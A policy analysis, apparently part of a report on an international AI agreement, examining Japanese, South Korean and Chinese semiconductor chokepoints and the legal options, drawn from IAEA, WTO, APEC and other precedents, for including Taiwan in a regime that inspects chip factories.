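Japan holds strong positions at several steps of chipmaking, though none of its companies is as famous as ASML. Before a lithography machine can print a pattern, another machine must coat the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light, and afterwards it must develop the exposed pattern. Japanese companies make about nine-tenths of the world's photoresist and nearly all of the kind that works with EUV light. Tokyo Electron sells about nine-tenths of the coating and developing machines, including practically all of those connected to EUV machines, so factories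 that use Dutch EUV machines depend on Japanese equipment too.

Silicon wafers give Japan a weaker claim. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, supply about half of them. Companies in Taiwan, Germany and South Korea supply most of the rest, and AI chips use only a small part of the total. By the formula above, if Japan cut off its supply, AI chipmakers could outbid others for the remaining half, though makers of cheaper chips would face serious shortages.

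Japan has the legal power. In July 2023 it began to require export licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment, in parallel with the Dutch controls. The rules did not name China, but they made sales easier to 42 friendly destinations that did not include it. The government has more direct control over JSR, one of the main photoresist makers, because a state-backed fund bought the company in 2024.

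The best evidence of how fast a Japanese cut-off would work comes from a dispute with South Korea. In July 2019, after South Korean courts had ordered Japanese companies to compensate wartime forced labourers, Japan tightened export licensing for three chemicals that Samsung and SK Hynix needed, including EUV photoresist. Photoresist spoils within months, so it can't be stockpiled for years, yet neither company had to stop production. Japan approved some licences after a delay, Samsung obtained photoresist from a Belgian factory partly owned by JSR, and South Korean companies learned to make more of the purified hydrogen fluoride they had been buying from Japan. By the time Japan lifted the restrictions in 2023, its suppliers had permanently lost some of their South Korean business.

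The episode is weak evidence about a complete embargo, because Japan never imposed one. But it shows that companies look for other suppliers as soon as they feel threatened, so even a mild restriction reduces a chokepoint's value. A complete embargo on photoresist would probably hurt leading-edge factories within a few months, once their stocks had run out or spoiled. Withholding coating machines would take as long to have an effect as withholding lithography machines, since both mainly limit new production lines.

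Japan is more exposed than the Netherlands to the loss of the Chinese market. China accounted for roughly 40 percent of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025. The MATCH Act would put Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon under the same pressure as ASML, as 葉 points out.

### South Korea's memory

In the second quarter of 2025, SK Hynix shipped about 62 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, the American company Micron 21 percent and Samsung 17 percent. Samsung has since begun shipping the newer HBM4 generation, so its share has probably risen. The split between SK Hynix and Samsung hardly matters to South Korea's claim, because Seoul has jurisdiction over both. Micron is only partly an American alternative, because it has made most of its high-bandwidth memory in Taiwan and Japan.

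Demand makes this position stronger. Memory had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines, including the EUV machines. (That offer also shows that South Korea's chokepoint depends on the Dutch one.)

A cut-off aimed at Nvidia would take effect quickly. Finishing an AI chip takes about five months after a memory factory starts work on the wafer, so if South Korean factories started no new wafers from today, deliveries of AI chips would collapse in about half a year. The collapse would come sooner if the factories stopped shipping finished memory.

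China had far more time because it expected the cut-off. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks there in December 2024, just before new US export controls took effect. In all, Chinese companies had built up more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026, so it has reduced the effect of the controls for more than a year.

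| What the state withholds | Time until it hurts | What delays it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New Dutch EUV machines | One to several years | Factories keep the machines they have |
| Dutch maintenance of those machines | Probably months | Spare parts and local engineers |
| Japanese photoresist | A few months | Stocks, which spoil |
| New Japanese coating machines | One to several years | Factories keep the machines they have |
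| South Korean memory, from Nvidia | Up to half a year | Chips already in production |
| South Korean memory, from China after 2024 | More than a year | A stockpile of over 10 million stacks |

The first four times are rough inferences from delivery times, shelf lives and the need for maintenance. The last one describes what actually happened.

South Korea's law also lets it license exports of strategic goods, so it meets all four conditions on paper. In practice, an American rule closed the Chinese market to Samsung's memory chips, and South Korea did not adopt its own equipment controls in 2023 when the Netherlands and Japan did.

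Seoul would find it hard to refuse either Washington or Beijing. Samsung makes roughly two-fifths of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes a similar share of its ordinary memory in Wuxi. China could close or harass these factories, and the United States can cut off the American equipment they need. Washington used to give both companies open-ended permission to supply their Chinese plants, but replaced it with yearly licences at the end of 2025. The MATCH Act would exempt existing plants in China as long as a company from outside the adversary countries owns and runs them. This exemption would benefit Samsung and SK Hynix considerably, but Congress could later remove it.

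South Korea has sometimes refused requests simply by not acting on them. When China barred Micron from important infrastructure projects in 2023, American officials reportedly wanted South Korean companies not to take over the lost sales. The South Korean government said the companies should decide. Such evasion works well in a trade dispute but is less useful under a treaty, which requires members to say in advance what they will do.

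### Whose chokepoint is it?

If the MATCH Act passes and works as intended, Washington could stop ASML from selling a machine to China without Dutch agreement. The Netherlands would still have a chokepoint of its own, because ASML would also need a Dutch license for the sale, and Washington cannot make the Dutch government grant one.

An American refusal may therefore be enough for a coalition that includes the United States and only wants to keep chips from outsiders. But if the members also want machines for themselves, American law cannot replace Dutch consent. A coalition of middle powers without the United States could legally refuse to sell machines to American factories, but the United States could then withhold the light source, and soon nobody would get new machines.

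One argument that these states have independent leverage is that the United States would lose a lot in a fight with them. Cutting ASML off from American technology would stop the supply of machines to Intel, Micron and the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips. This would wreck America's own AI industry, so the threat is hard to believe. American behaviour fits this view. Washington spent years negotiating the 2023 controls, and when it extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan. Even the MATCH Act begins with 150 days of diplomacy and allows officials to lift the American controls from any ally that adopts its own. Japan's action against South Korea is stronger evidence, because Tokyo used its chokepoint for its own reasons against another American ally when Washington wanted the two to settle.

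These states can also offer physical access, which the foreign direct product rule cannot provide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking AI chips through their supply chain, which is narrow enough to monitor, rather than searching for secret data centres. Monitoring could begin at the factories where chips are made. Only South Korea can let inspectors into SK Hynix's plants or require the company to open its sales records. Each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips carries eight stacks of memory, so if eight million stacks went missing from the records, inspectors would know to look for about a million undeclared chips. This is Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect, and it may be more useful to a coalition that wants to verify a halt than the power to withhold supplies.

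The case against independent leverage is that allied companies and governments have given way to American pressure before. SWIFT is subject to Belgian law, and the EU opposed the renewed American sanctions on Iran in 2018, but SWIFT still disconnected Iranian banks because it had too much to lose in the United States. ASML, Tokyo Electron and Samsung are similarly exposed, since they have American customers, staff and technology. The Dutch let the EUV licence lapse after American lobbying, and the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 followed American ones from 2022. South Korea and Japan rely on American troops for their defence, and the Netherlands relies on NATO. The Dutch campaign against the MATCH Act has so far consisted of visits, letters and appeals. No Dutch minister appears to have suggested withholding machines from American buyers, which is the one threat that would use the chokepoint.

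The second case is stronger where the United States has firmly decided what it wants. None of the three governments has openly used its position against Washington, and it would be rash to design a treaty that relied on one of them doing so. But they would still be useful to a coalition that includes the United States. ASML obeys an American order because it fears punishment, whereas Dutch customs officers and courts can enforce a Dutch order directly. A founder that resents the rules can also enforce them lazily. If Congress compels the Dutch in December, they may be reluctant when an American president invites them to found an AI agency the following year.

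To take account of this, a coalition could write the fourth condition to require either that a state be able to withhold the product under its own law or that no other state be able to stop the same sale. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all meet the first requirement, but none meets the second. Even the United States might fail the second, just as it would fail if revocable chips did not count towards a state's compute stock. Only the first is practical, but drafters who adopt it should admit that several states may qualify through the same machine.

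### How far Chinese substitutes have come

On the third condition, years to replace, China remains a long way behind in lithography. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. Such a prototype is still far from a machine that can run day and night in a factory. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI also thinks China's own advanced lithography is unlikely to be ready before 2030.

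China is advancing faster in memory. CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer, was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for high-bandwidth memory at the end of 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects 30,000 a month in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. The MATCH Act would target this expansion, because the equipment it names includes the tools that etch and fill the vertical connections between stacked memory layers. The bill would also cut off every CXMT plant from foreign equipment and technical support, according to the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), who is one of its sponsors.

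The effect on AI chips is clearest at Huawei, China's leading designer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. But Huawei's chips are much slower, so its output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's estimates, the share reaches only 6 percent.

Much of that 4 percent still comes from abroad. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips will have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and most of the others depend on old stock or smuggled parts. Epoch AI works out separately what Huawei could do with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, and splits the gap with Nvidia into two factors:

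| | Nvidia's advantage in usable memory | Its advantage in computing per unit of memory | Total gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 73 times | 2.7 times | About 200 times |
| 2028 | 11 times | 9 times | About 100 times |

Nvidia's total advantage over Huawei halves in two years, while its advantage in memory falls by more than five-sixths. South Korea's chokepoint is therefore weakening much faster than China's overall position is improving. By 2028, Huawei's weaker processors will account for nearly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, and those processors depend on lithography. If a coalition ranked its members by how much they help hold China back, the Netherlands would become more important over this period and South Korea less so.

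The gap looks smaller by other measures. In memory bandwidth, which limits many tasks more than arithmetic does, Huawei's output from Chinese memory would rise from 1.4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 percent in 2028. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which is at most 18 percent of what Nvidia may produce in 2028 but more than half of Nvidia's output today. Such a lead could satisfy a coalition that wants to keep China behind, but not one that wants to stop any state from training above a fixed number of FLOP.

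Industry and government disagree over whether withholding chipmaking tools from China backfires. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that limiting sales only pushes Chinese rivals to develop their own machines faster, though he has an obvious interest in the answer. Brian Mast, who chairs the committee that approved the bill in April, expects the Chinese to be unable to make their own chips without these tools for years, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). Both may be right. China was spending heavily on its own chip industry long before the controls, so they cannot have caused the whole effort, but a Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to put up with an unproven local machine. The most important question is how long a coalition will need its chokepoints. If it needs them for only five years, it can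 use them up, but if it expects to need them for twenty, it should use them sparingly.

### Rare earths, helium and the edge of the test

None of the four conditions requires high technology, so states that supply raw materials can also try to meet them. Of these, China has by far the best claim. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals whose uses include the magnets and precision motors in chipmaking machines. For some of the heavier ones, its share is close to 100 percent. New refineries take years to build, and Beijing has the law it needs. In October 2025 it announced licensing requirements for foreign-made goods containing as little as 0.1 percent Chinese rare earths by value, with case-by-case review for uses in advanced chips. The rules closely resembled the American ones that Beijing was responding to. Beijing suspended them within weeks as part of a truce with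 Washington.

Chipmaking uses only small amounts of these metals, so by the formula its suppliers could outbid carmakers for whatever China didn't control. This works for the common rare earths, but China may control nearly all the supply of the heavier ones, in which case even a small need would go unmet. China used its control against Japan in 2010, when it held back shipments during a dispute over islands. Japan then financed an Australian producer and reduced its dependence, but more than a decade later it still bought most of its rare earths from China.

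Qatar's helium would qualify only under a loose reading. Chip factories use helium to cool wafers, and for some of that cooling they have no good substitute. They can't stockpile it for long because liquid helium boils off within weeks, and South Korea has been buying well over half of its supply from Qatar. The Qatari state also owns the producer. But when Saudi Arabia closed its border in June 2017, Qatar had to shut its helium plants for several weeks, and chip production continued. Qatar fails the first condition because other suppliers can cover what chipmakers need. The gas also leaves by ship through the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran could interrupt the supply.

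If drafters require an actual shortage for AI chipmakers, they keep Qatar out but let China in. They could try to exclude China by counting only manufactured goods, but refined metals are manufactured too, and the rule would look like a pretext. If the coalition exists to deny chips to China, its founders would do better to exclude China by name. If it exists to halt or inspect frontier training, they need China anyway, and rare earths are one more reason to invite it.

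## Taiwan: a chip producer that most international organizations do not admit as a state

A coalition that invites China, whether for its developers or its rare earths, will find it harder to include Taiwan. China regards the island as its own territory and objects when other governments treat it as a state. Yet Taiwan's claim under the chokepoint test is at least as strong as the Netherlands' claim. TSMC makes chips to other companies' designs and earns about 70 percent of the world's revenue from such work. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90 percent.

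Samsung and Intel can make chips near this level too. Tesla gave Samsung a $16.5 billion order in 2025, but Nvidia, AMD and Google still rely on TSMC for their main AI processors. TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging, and the companies that take its overflow are largely Taiwanese.

Taiwan also has the legal power that the test requires. In June 2025 its government began requiring exporters to get a licence before supplying Huawei and SMIC. Three months later it used chips in a dispute over its diplomatic standing. South Africa had told Taiwan to move its representative office out of Pretoria, the capital, and Taipei announced that 47 products, mainly chips, would need approval before export to South Africa. It suspended the measure within two days, saying that South Africa had asked for talks. The trade was small, but founders of an AI agreement should expect Taipei to link chips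 to recognition again.

### Arizona, Kumamoto and Dresden

TSMC plans six chip factories in Arizona. One was running by the spring of 2026, reportedly with few defective chips. It has made processors for Nvidia since 2025, but the wafers have had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The American company Amkor is building a packaging plant nearby that should start production in 2028. TSMC expects the finished Arizona site to hold about 30 percent of the company's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips.

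The Trump administration wants domestic factories to meet 40 percent of American demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. In a January 2026 trade agreement, Taiwanese companies committed to investing $250 billion in the United States. Taiwan's government has said that moving 40 percent of its chip capacity is impossible. The Stimson Center expects that factories in Arizona will need time before they supply a substantial part of American demand.

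TSMC's factories in Japan and Germany matter much less for AI. Its plant in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, opened in 2024 and makes older types of chips for products such as cars and cameras. A second plant there is meant to make 3-nanometre chips, which would be advanced enough for AI. The factory TSMC is building in Dresden with Bosch, Infineon and NXP is also for older types and should open in 2027.

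### Could inspectors count new chips without Taiwan?

The best place for inspectors to start a register of new AI chips is at the packaging plants, where they could number each finished chip. If every state except Taiwan took part, the coalition could still estimate the total number of new chips fairly well from memory sales and Nvidia's orders.

Nvidia's order book would not show that a TSMC customer had lied about who its chips were for. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a TSMC die inside, despite the American ban of 2020. TSMC cut off Sophgo, a Chinese design company whose order apparently matched the die, though Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. Later estimates put the number of such dies at more than two million. The order was in TSMC's files and did not involve Nvidia.

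A complete register of new chips therefore requires Taiwan's cooperation, though a rough total could be made without it. The register would depend less on Taiwan if the site in Arizona were finished, but it would still need Taiwan's cooperation because most of the newest capacity would remain on the island. Taiwan's records do not cover the chips that SMIC makes for Huawei, which only China can open to inspection.

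The coalition needs Taiwan to give it access to factories and their records, and Taiwan could in principle do so without having a seat. No one else can provide that access. The United States can forbid TSMC to make a sale but has no right to send inspectors into a factory in Hsinchu, and Beijing, which claims sovereignty over Taiwan, doesn't control who enters the factory.

### What Resolution 2758 says

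The Republic of China, whose government withdrew to Taiwan after losing the mainland in 1949, held China's seat at the United Nations until 1971. On 25 October 1971, the General Assembly adopted Resolution 2758, which does not mention Taiwan, by 76 votes to 35. The Assembly recognised the representatives of the People's Republic as the only legitimate representatives of China to the UN. It also decided to "expel forthwith the representatives of Chiang Kai-shek", then the leader in Taipei, from the UN and all related organisations.

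Beijing holds that UN General Assembly Resolution 2758 settled who represents the whole of China, including Taiwan. Both Beijing and Taipei said at the time that Taiwan was part of China, and an American proposal to seat both governments never came to a vote. If so, Taiwan has no separate standing in intergovernmental bodies and can take part only on terms that Beijing accepts. The UN Secretariat has largely acted on this view, and in 2007 it cited the resolution when it returned Taiwan's application for membership.

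Taiwan's government answers that the resolution decided who speaks for China but did not give Beijing the right to speak for Taiwan's 23 million people, whom it has never governed. President Lai Ching-te rejects Beijing's claim to sovereignty over Taiwan. The opposition Kuomintang, Chiang's old party, is more willing to say that both sides belong to one China, by which it means the Republic of China.

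Since 1979 the United States has recognised the People's Republic as the sole legal government of China, but it only "acknowledges" the Chinese view that Taiwan is part of China. The Congressional Research Service's *Taiwan*, a collection of the main documents, includes the "six assurances" of 1982, one of which was that the United States would not become involved in determining Taiwan's sovereignty. American officials read Resolution 2758 as a decision about China's seat that does not prevent Taiwan from taking part in UN bodies. They support Taiwan's membership in organisations that don't require statehood, and what they call "meaningful participation" in those that do.

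The American reading is closer to the resolution's text, and the General Assembly has no general power to decide who owns a territory. But Beijing's reading better matches what has happened since, because UN bodies have rarely let Taiwan in without China's agreement. Founders who mainly want inspectors inside TSMC don't have to settle the argument, but they do have to decide whether to set up their agency within the UN. A specialised agency of the UN would inherit the dispute, whereas a separate treaty with its own secretariat would not automatically fall under the resolution.

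### Statehood clauses and the power to say no

Many treaties are open only to states that belong to the UN or one of its agencies, which excludes Taiwan without naming it. Opening a treaty to "all states" may not help either. If the UN Secretary-General is the depositary, who receives the signatures, the Secretariat follows the General Assembly on what counts as a state. Only about a dozen governments have formal relations with Taipei.

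The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 had three depositaries, in Washington, London and Moscow, so that a government that some parties did not recognise could still sign in a capital that did. Taiwan ratified that treaty in Washington, and later ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty there too. China declared the second ratification void when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992, but Taiwan still observes the treaty and the United States treats Taiwan as bound by it. This arrangement would be harder to repeat because all three capitals now recognise Beijing.

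China's influence also depends on the rule for admitting new members. Under consensus, any member can keep Taiwan out. MIRI's draft gives China the same power through its veto on the Executive Council. A two-thirds rule looks safer for Taiwan, but China could still block its admission with the support of just one other government in a coalition of the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, where admitting a sixth member would take four votes. China might well find that support, judging by what happened at the launch of Pax Silica.

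### Nuclear inspections after 1971

Nuclear energy provides the most useful precedent for inspecting TSMC. Under a 1955 agreement, the United States supplied Taiwan with nuclear equipment and had the right to check that Taiwan used it peacefully. The IAEA took over these checks in 1964. On 6 December 1971, six weeks after Resolution 2758, the IAEA, the United States and Taiwan signed a new agreement to continue them. Three days later, the IAEA's board recognised Beijing as the government entitled to represent China.

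The clauses are in IAEA's *The Text of a Safeguards Transfer Agreement Relating to a Bilateral Agreement* (1972), better known as INFCIRC/158, and they work roughly as follows:

1. The agency keeps an inventory of the material, equipment and facilities that the agreement covers. Taipei promises not to use anything on it for a military purpose.
2. Washington and Taipei jointly notify the agency of each transfer from the United States, and the agency has 30 days to list the items or explain that it cannot safeguard them.
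3. While an item is on Taiwan's inventory, the American right to inspect it is suspended.
4. If the agency can no longer give its assurance, the item drops off the inventory. The agency may then pass what it knows to Washington, so that the United States can use its own rights again.
5. Any of the three parties can leave on six months' notice, although safeguards continue on certain nuclear material produced under the agreement.

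The fourth step matters most if China is in the agency. If Beijing persuaded the board to stop inspections in Taiwan, the American right to inspect the facilities would revive, so they would still be monitored. Beijing would therefore have little reason to stop the inspections, and Taipei would gain nothing by provoking it to do so.

The arrangement has outlasted both the American break with Taipei in 1979 and China's entry into the IAEA in 1984. After the break, the Taiwan Relations Act kept existing agreements in force, and the two sides began making new ones through nominally private offices, the American Institute in Taiwan and its Taiwanese counterpart. The two sides have since used the same channel for newer technology. In the American Institute in Taiwan's *Joint Declaration on 5G Security* (2020), the two offices acted "on behalf of their respective authorities", a phrase that avoids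 calling either authority a government.

The IAEA describes its dealings with Taiwan as non-governmental. Its website lists the 1971 agreement under "China", while Taiwan's nuclear regulator publishes the IAEA document on its own site. Neither Taipei nor Beijing has had to give up its position on Taiwan's status.

Taiwan tried to get the bomb despite inspections. A separate IAEA agreement of 1969 covered the Canadian-supplied Taiwan Research Reactor, which produced plutonium. American pressure stopped suspicious work in the late 1970s, and in 1988, after a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist defected, the United States made Taiwan shut the reactor down. The IAEA carried out routine checks, but the United States had the leverage to act on a suspicion. An AI agency would probably depend on American leverage too.

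The comparison fails in one respect, because the United States has no right to inspect TSMC's factories today. In 1971 it already had a right to inspect, which the agency could take over. Washington and Taipei would have to create such a right for TSMC's factories, perhaps in return for American chipmaking equipment or as part of a trade deal, before an AI agency could take it over.

### Customs territories and fishing entities

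Two other organisations found a legal category that fits Taiwan without calling it a state. Under Article XII of the agreement that set up the World Trade Organization (WTO), a "separate customs territory" can join if it has full autonomy over its external trade. Taiwan became a member in January 2002 as the "Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu", which lists the islands that it governs. It has the same vote as any other member and has brought trade disputes of its own. (It is also how Taiwan came to take part in the Information Technology Agreement, which cut tariffs on electronics.)

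China could accept Taiwan's entry as a customs territory for two reasons. Hong Kong had already joined world trade talks on the same basis, so the category did not imply independence. Trade negotiators had also agreed in 1992 to deal with China's application first, and in November 2001 ministers approved China one day and Taiwan the next.

The Pacific tuna convention of 2000 uses an even narrower category, the "fishing entity". An entity whose boats catch tuna in the area can bind itself to the rules by delivering a written promise to New Zealand, the depositary. Taiwan did so and takes part in the commission's decisions as Chinese Taipei, alongside China. The commission sets catch limits and runs a system for boarding and inspecting boats at sea. A state and a fishing entity inspect each other's boats only if the state has notified the commission that it accepts this, so China and Taiwan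 do not have to do so.

An AI agreement could adapt either category. A clause modelled on the tuna convention might allow any authority that fully controls access to factories fabricating or packaging AI chips to bind itself by a written instrument. The agreement could also copy the opt-out on inspection, since both governments would probably insist on keeping Chinese inspectors out of TSMC and Taiwanese inspectors out of SMIC.

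The WTO's category is more familiar, but it is based on autonomy over trade. It would fit a promise to license chip exports very well and a promise to admit weapons-style inspectors less well. Beijing could say that inspecting strategic factories is a matter of national security, so only sovereign states can agree to it.

### "Chinese Taipei" in Shenzhen

The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), whose decisions are not binding, calls its members "economies". China, Hong Kong and Taiwan all joined in 1991 under a memorandum that fixed Taiwan's name as "Chinese Taipei" and limited which officials it could send. Taiwan's president has sent a representative to the leaders' meetings since the first one, in Seattle in 1993 (星島日報, *深圳APEC*, 2026).

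China hosted APEC in 2026, which tested how much the arrangement protects a member when the host denies that it is a state. Taipei asked Beijing for a written guarantee of equal treatment. In Global Times' *Taiwan region can attend APEC meeting by following one-China principle* (2026), a spokesperson for China's Taiwan Affairs Office was asked about Taiwanese complaints that the invitation came by email instead of by letter. The spokesperson said that Taiwan could attend if it respected the one-China principle, the memorandum and established practice.

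Taiwan attended the APEC summit in China. Lai sent Stan Shih, the founder of the computer maker Acer and Taiwan's envoy in 2007. AsiaOne's *Taiwan is taking part in APEC China summit on an 'equal basis'* (2026) reports that Lai presented this as participation on equal terms, and that a spokesperson promised to demand immediate correction of any unfair treatment. Shih said before the meeting that he would "actively" engage with the other members, according to Reuters' *Taiwan's APEC envoy says he will speak with other members* (2026). EconoTimes' *Taiwan Keeps APEC Seat as Scholars Warn of Great-Power Exclusion* (2026) reports that members discussed AI among other subjects at the summit on 18 and 19 November, and that all 21 economies adopted the closing document.

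Taiwan and China held 17 rounds of consultation over Taiwan's participation in APEC, a member of the Taiwanese delegation said in 三立新聞網's *新聞幕後／爭平等尊嚴參與！兩岸為APEC磋商17次 認邀請函爭議屬特例* (2026). The talks began in late 2024, when China sought to host, and one early question was whether Taiwan would agree to that. Taiwan also wanted assurances that its delegates could enter and leave China safely. The delegate said that China had obstructed the attendance of Taiwanese ministers and that Taipei regarded the year's treatment as an exception, not a precedent. But Taiwan's finance minister led its delegation to an APEC meeting in Hong Kong in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *Finance minister leads Taiwan delegation to APEC meeting in Hong Kong* (2026).

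Taiwan remained a full member even when the host was hostile, though on worse terms than usual. This account comes from the Taiwanese side, which had reason to stress how hard it had fought, but Beijing also said publicly that Taiwan could attend, subject to conditions. An AI agency would face the same trouble whenever it met in Shanghai or Beijing. Its founders could avoid much of it by placing the headquarters in a neutral city and holding all meetings on Taiwan's inspections there.

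### Invitations from the WHO and the aviation agency

Observer status has been much less durable than membership. The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) invited Taiwan to observe its annual assembly every year from 2009 to 2016, again as Chinese Taipei. The invitations began after the Kuomintang's Ma Ying-jeou became president in 2008 and improved relations with Beijing. The last one came shortly before Tsai Ing-wen, of the party that Lai now leads, took office, and it referred to Resolution 2758 and the one-China principle. Taiwan has received no invitation since, and no clause entitled it to one.

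The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) made a similar gesture only once, when the president of its council invited the head of Taiwan's aviation authority to its 2013 assembly as a guest. ICAO did not invite Taiwan in 2016, and a spokesperson explained that the earlier invitation had been at China's request. Taiwan manages busy airspace, and its controllers use ICAO's safety standards, but its practical importance to aviation did not get it another invitation.

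This suggests that TSMC's importance will not by itself secure a lasting place for Taiwan. Aviation safety needed Taiwanese cooperation as much in 2016 as in 2013, but the government in Taipei had changed, and so had Beijing's attitude to it. If a fab inspection system relied on a yearly invitation, a Taiwanese election could interrupt it.

### Coalitions without China

Taiwan can join international initiatives more easily when China is absent. In 2022 it joined the United States, Japan, Britain and dozens of others in signing the Declaration for the Future of the Internet, a set of non-binding principles. Audrey Tang, then a minister, signed for Taiwan at an online ceremony hosted by the White House (Taipei Times, 2022). China did not sign. A year later, the Government of the Netherlands (2023) published a list of endorsers of a call for responsible military use of AI, made at a summit in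 The Hague. The list included China but not Taiwan. It also included Palestine, which many Western governments did not then recognise, so universal recognition cannot have been a condition for inclusion. These two non-binding texts fit the pattern, but they are thin evidence for it.

Pax Silica is meant to secure the supply of chips and AI hardware among American partners, and China has no part in it, so Taiwan is an obvious member. Yet Taiwan attended the first summit in December 2025 only as a guest. Heidlage and Kolluru report in *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies* that two founding members had asked to limit Taiwan's participation. They cite unnamed sources and do not identify the members, so the claim calls for some caution. If it is true, governments that fear Beijing's reaction may act on its objections even in groups that China does not belong to.

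American officials denied that Taiwan had been sidelined. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica, said Taiwan "was at the table" for the sessions on manufacturing and semiconductors, according to Focus Taiwan. The State Department had left Taiwan off its list of participants the day before the summit, but a later fact sheet listed Taiwan, the EU, Canada and the OECD as making "guest contributions".

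The next step was a bilateral statement, which American and Taiwanese representatives signed in Virginia on 27 January 2026. According to Focus Taiwan, the two sides "endorse the principles" of the Pax Silica declaration and promise to coordinate closely with its signatories. A deputy minister represented Taiwan at the second summit, in June, as a "non-signatory participant" (Focus Taiwan's *U.S. urges trusted partners to safeguard AI technologies at summit* (2026)). The State Department's account of that summit, as relayed in Taiwan Sun's *US State Department to pilot AI supply chain platform in Panama* (2026), also distinguished Taiwan from the 24 signatories and mentioned its separate endorsement. Taiwan is now in effect an observer that has endorsed the declaration's principles without signing it.

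How much Taiwan loses by not being a signatory is debatable. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policies, so signing would give Taiwan hardly any new legal rights. But Elcano also expects the grouping to divide allies, who would get priority in a crisis, from clients who only buy, and Taiwan would want to be sure which it was. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, found the criteria for participants unclear and listed Taiwan's absence from the signatories among the design's weaknesses. That criticism is fair if the grouping is meant to represent the chip supply chain, but if the US government only wants Taiwan's cooperation, it already has that through other agreements.

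In September 2026 Taiwan also launched the World Alliance for Disaster Management, which Lai described as the first intergovernmental organisation it had established in 55 years. Huljak (2026), in *A table, not a seat*, says the alliance shows both the uses and the limits of Taiwan's soft power. Taiwan could convene a chip agency in the same way, but it would have little chance of bringing in China, or even some of the governments that hesitated over Pax Silica.

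### Which of these would open a TSMC factory

The table shows how each arrangement would work under an AI agreement whose inspectors need regular access to chip factories. "Vote" means a formal role in the agency's decisions.

| Arrangement | Taiwan's vote | What inspectors would get | If China is a founder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inspection agreement with the US and Taiwan (IAEA) | No | Legal access to listed factories | Survives, especially if signed first |
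| Separate customs territory (WTO) | Yes | The same access as in other members | Possible if part of the founding bargain |
| Chip-producing entity, after the fishing entity | Yes | The same access, with opt-outs between pairs | Possible if part of the founding bargain |
| "Chinese Taipei" as an economy (APEC) | Yes | No access without further clauses | Survives, with disputes over protocol |
| Observer by invitation (WHO, ICAO) | No | Nothing | Lasts while Beijing agrees |
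| Endorsement without signature (Pax Silica) | No | Nothing binding | Only as a separate bilateral text |
| Signature as Taiwan (Future of the Internet) | Yes, if the body votes | Whatever the text provides | Not realistic |

If China is a founder, an agreement modelled on INFCIRC/158 is the safest choice, because Beijing would not have to sign it or agree to admit Taiwan to any organization. The agency would still need authority to conclude the agreement, and a board on which China had a veto could refuse that authority. The founders should therefore write it into the treaty, or have the agency sign with Taipei before China's membership takes effect, which is close to what happened in December 1971.

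Taiwan could join alongside China as a customs territory or a chip-producing entity, but probably only if negotiators settle its seat at the same time as China's entry. China wanted to join the WTO badly enough to accept Taiwan's membership. It might do the same to join an AI agreement, above all because TSMC's records would show how many chips American developers receive. Once China is a member, it has much less reason to make that concession.

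Beijing could also sign for the whole of China and claim that its signature covers Taiwan. The claim would not give anyone access to Taiwan's factories, and Taipei might refuse to cooperate to avoid seeming to accept it. A clause saying that the agreement leaves every party's view of Taiwan's status unchanged would help. The four powers that occupied Berlin did something similar in 1971. They could not agree on what the territory was, so they called it "the relevant area" and regulated traffic to it.

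If China were not a founder, the others could let Taiwan sign under its own name. Pax Silica suggests that some of them would still hesitate. Admitting Taiwan under a technical category might then get it a vote sooner than arguing about its name. The founders could also still use the inspection agreement, which would cover TSMC while members argued about Taiwan's seat and would remain in force if China joined later.

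### Whether Taipei would accept duties without a vote

Taiwan observes several arms control treaties whose meetings it can't attend, and has done so for more than half a century in the nuclear case. It also endorsed Pax Silica without becoming a signatory. Its governments have generally preferred taking part on imperfect terms to being left out, and Lai's government sent an envoy to Shenzhen even after the quarrel over the invitation.

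But the nuclear duties did little harm to Taiwan's economy, whereas an AI agreement would affect TSMC, its most important company. It would also affect what many Taiwanese call the silicon shield, the idea that other countries will help defend the island because they need its chips. The Stimson Center reports that American pressure to move production abroad has already reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States. If inspectors also seemed to be learning TSMC's production methods, many would see another step toward moving the industry abroad. Counting finished chips and customers requires far less information, and the agreement could deny inspectors access to the production methods.

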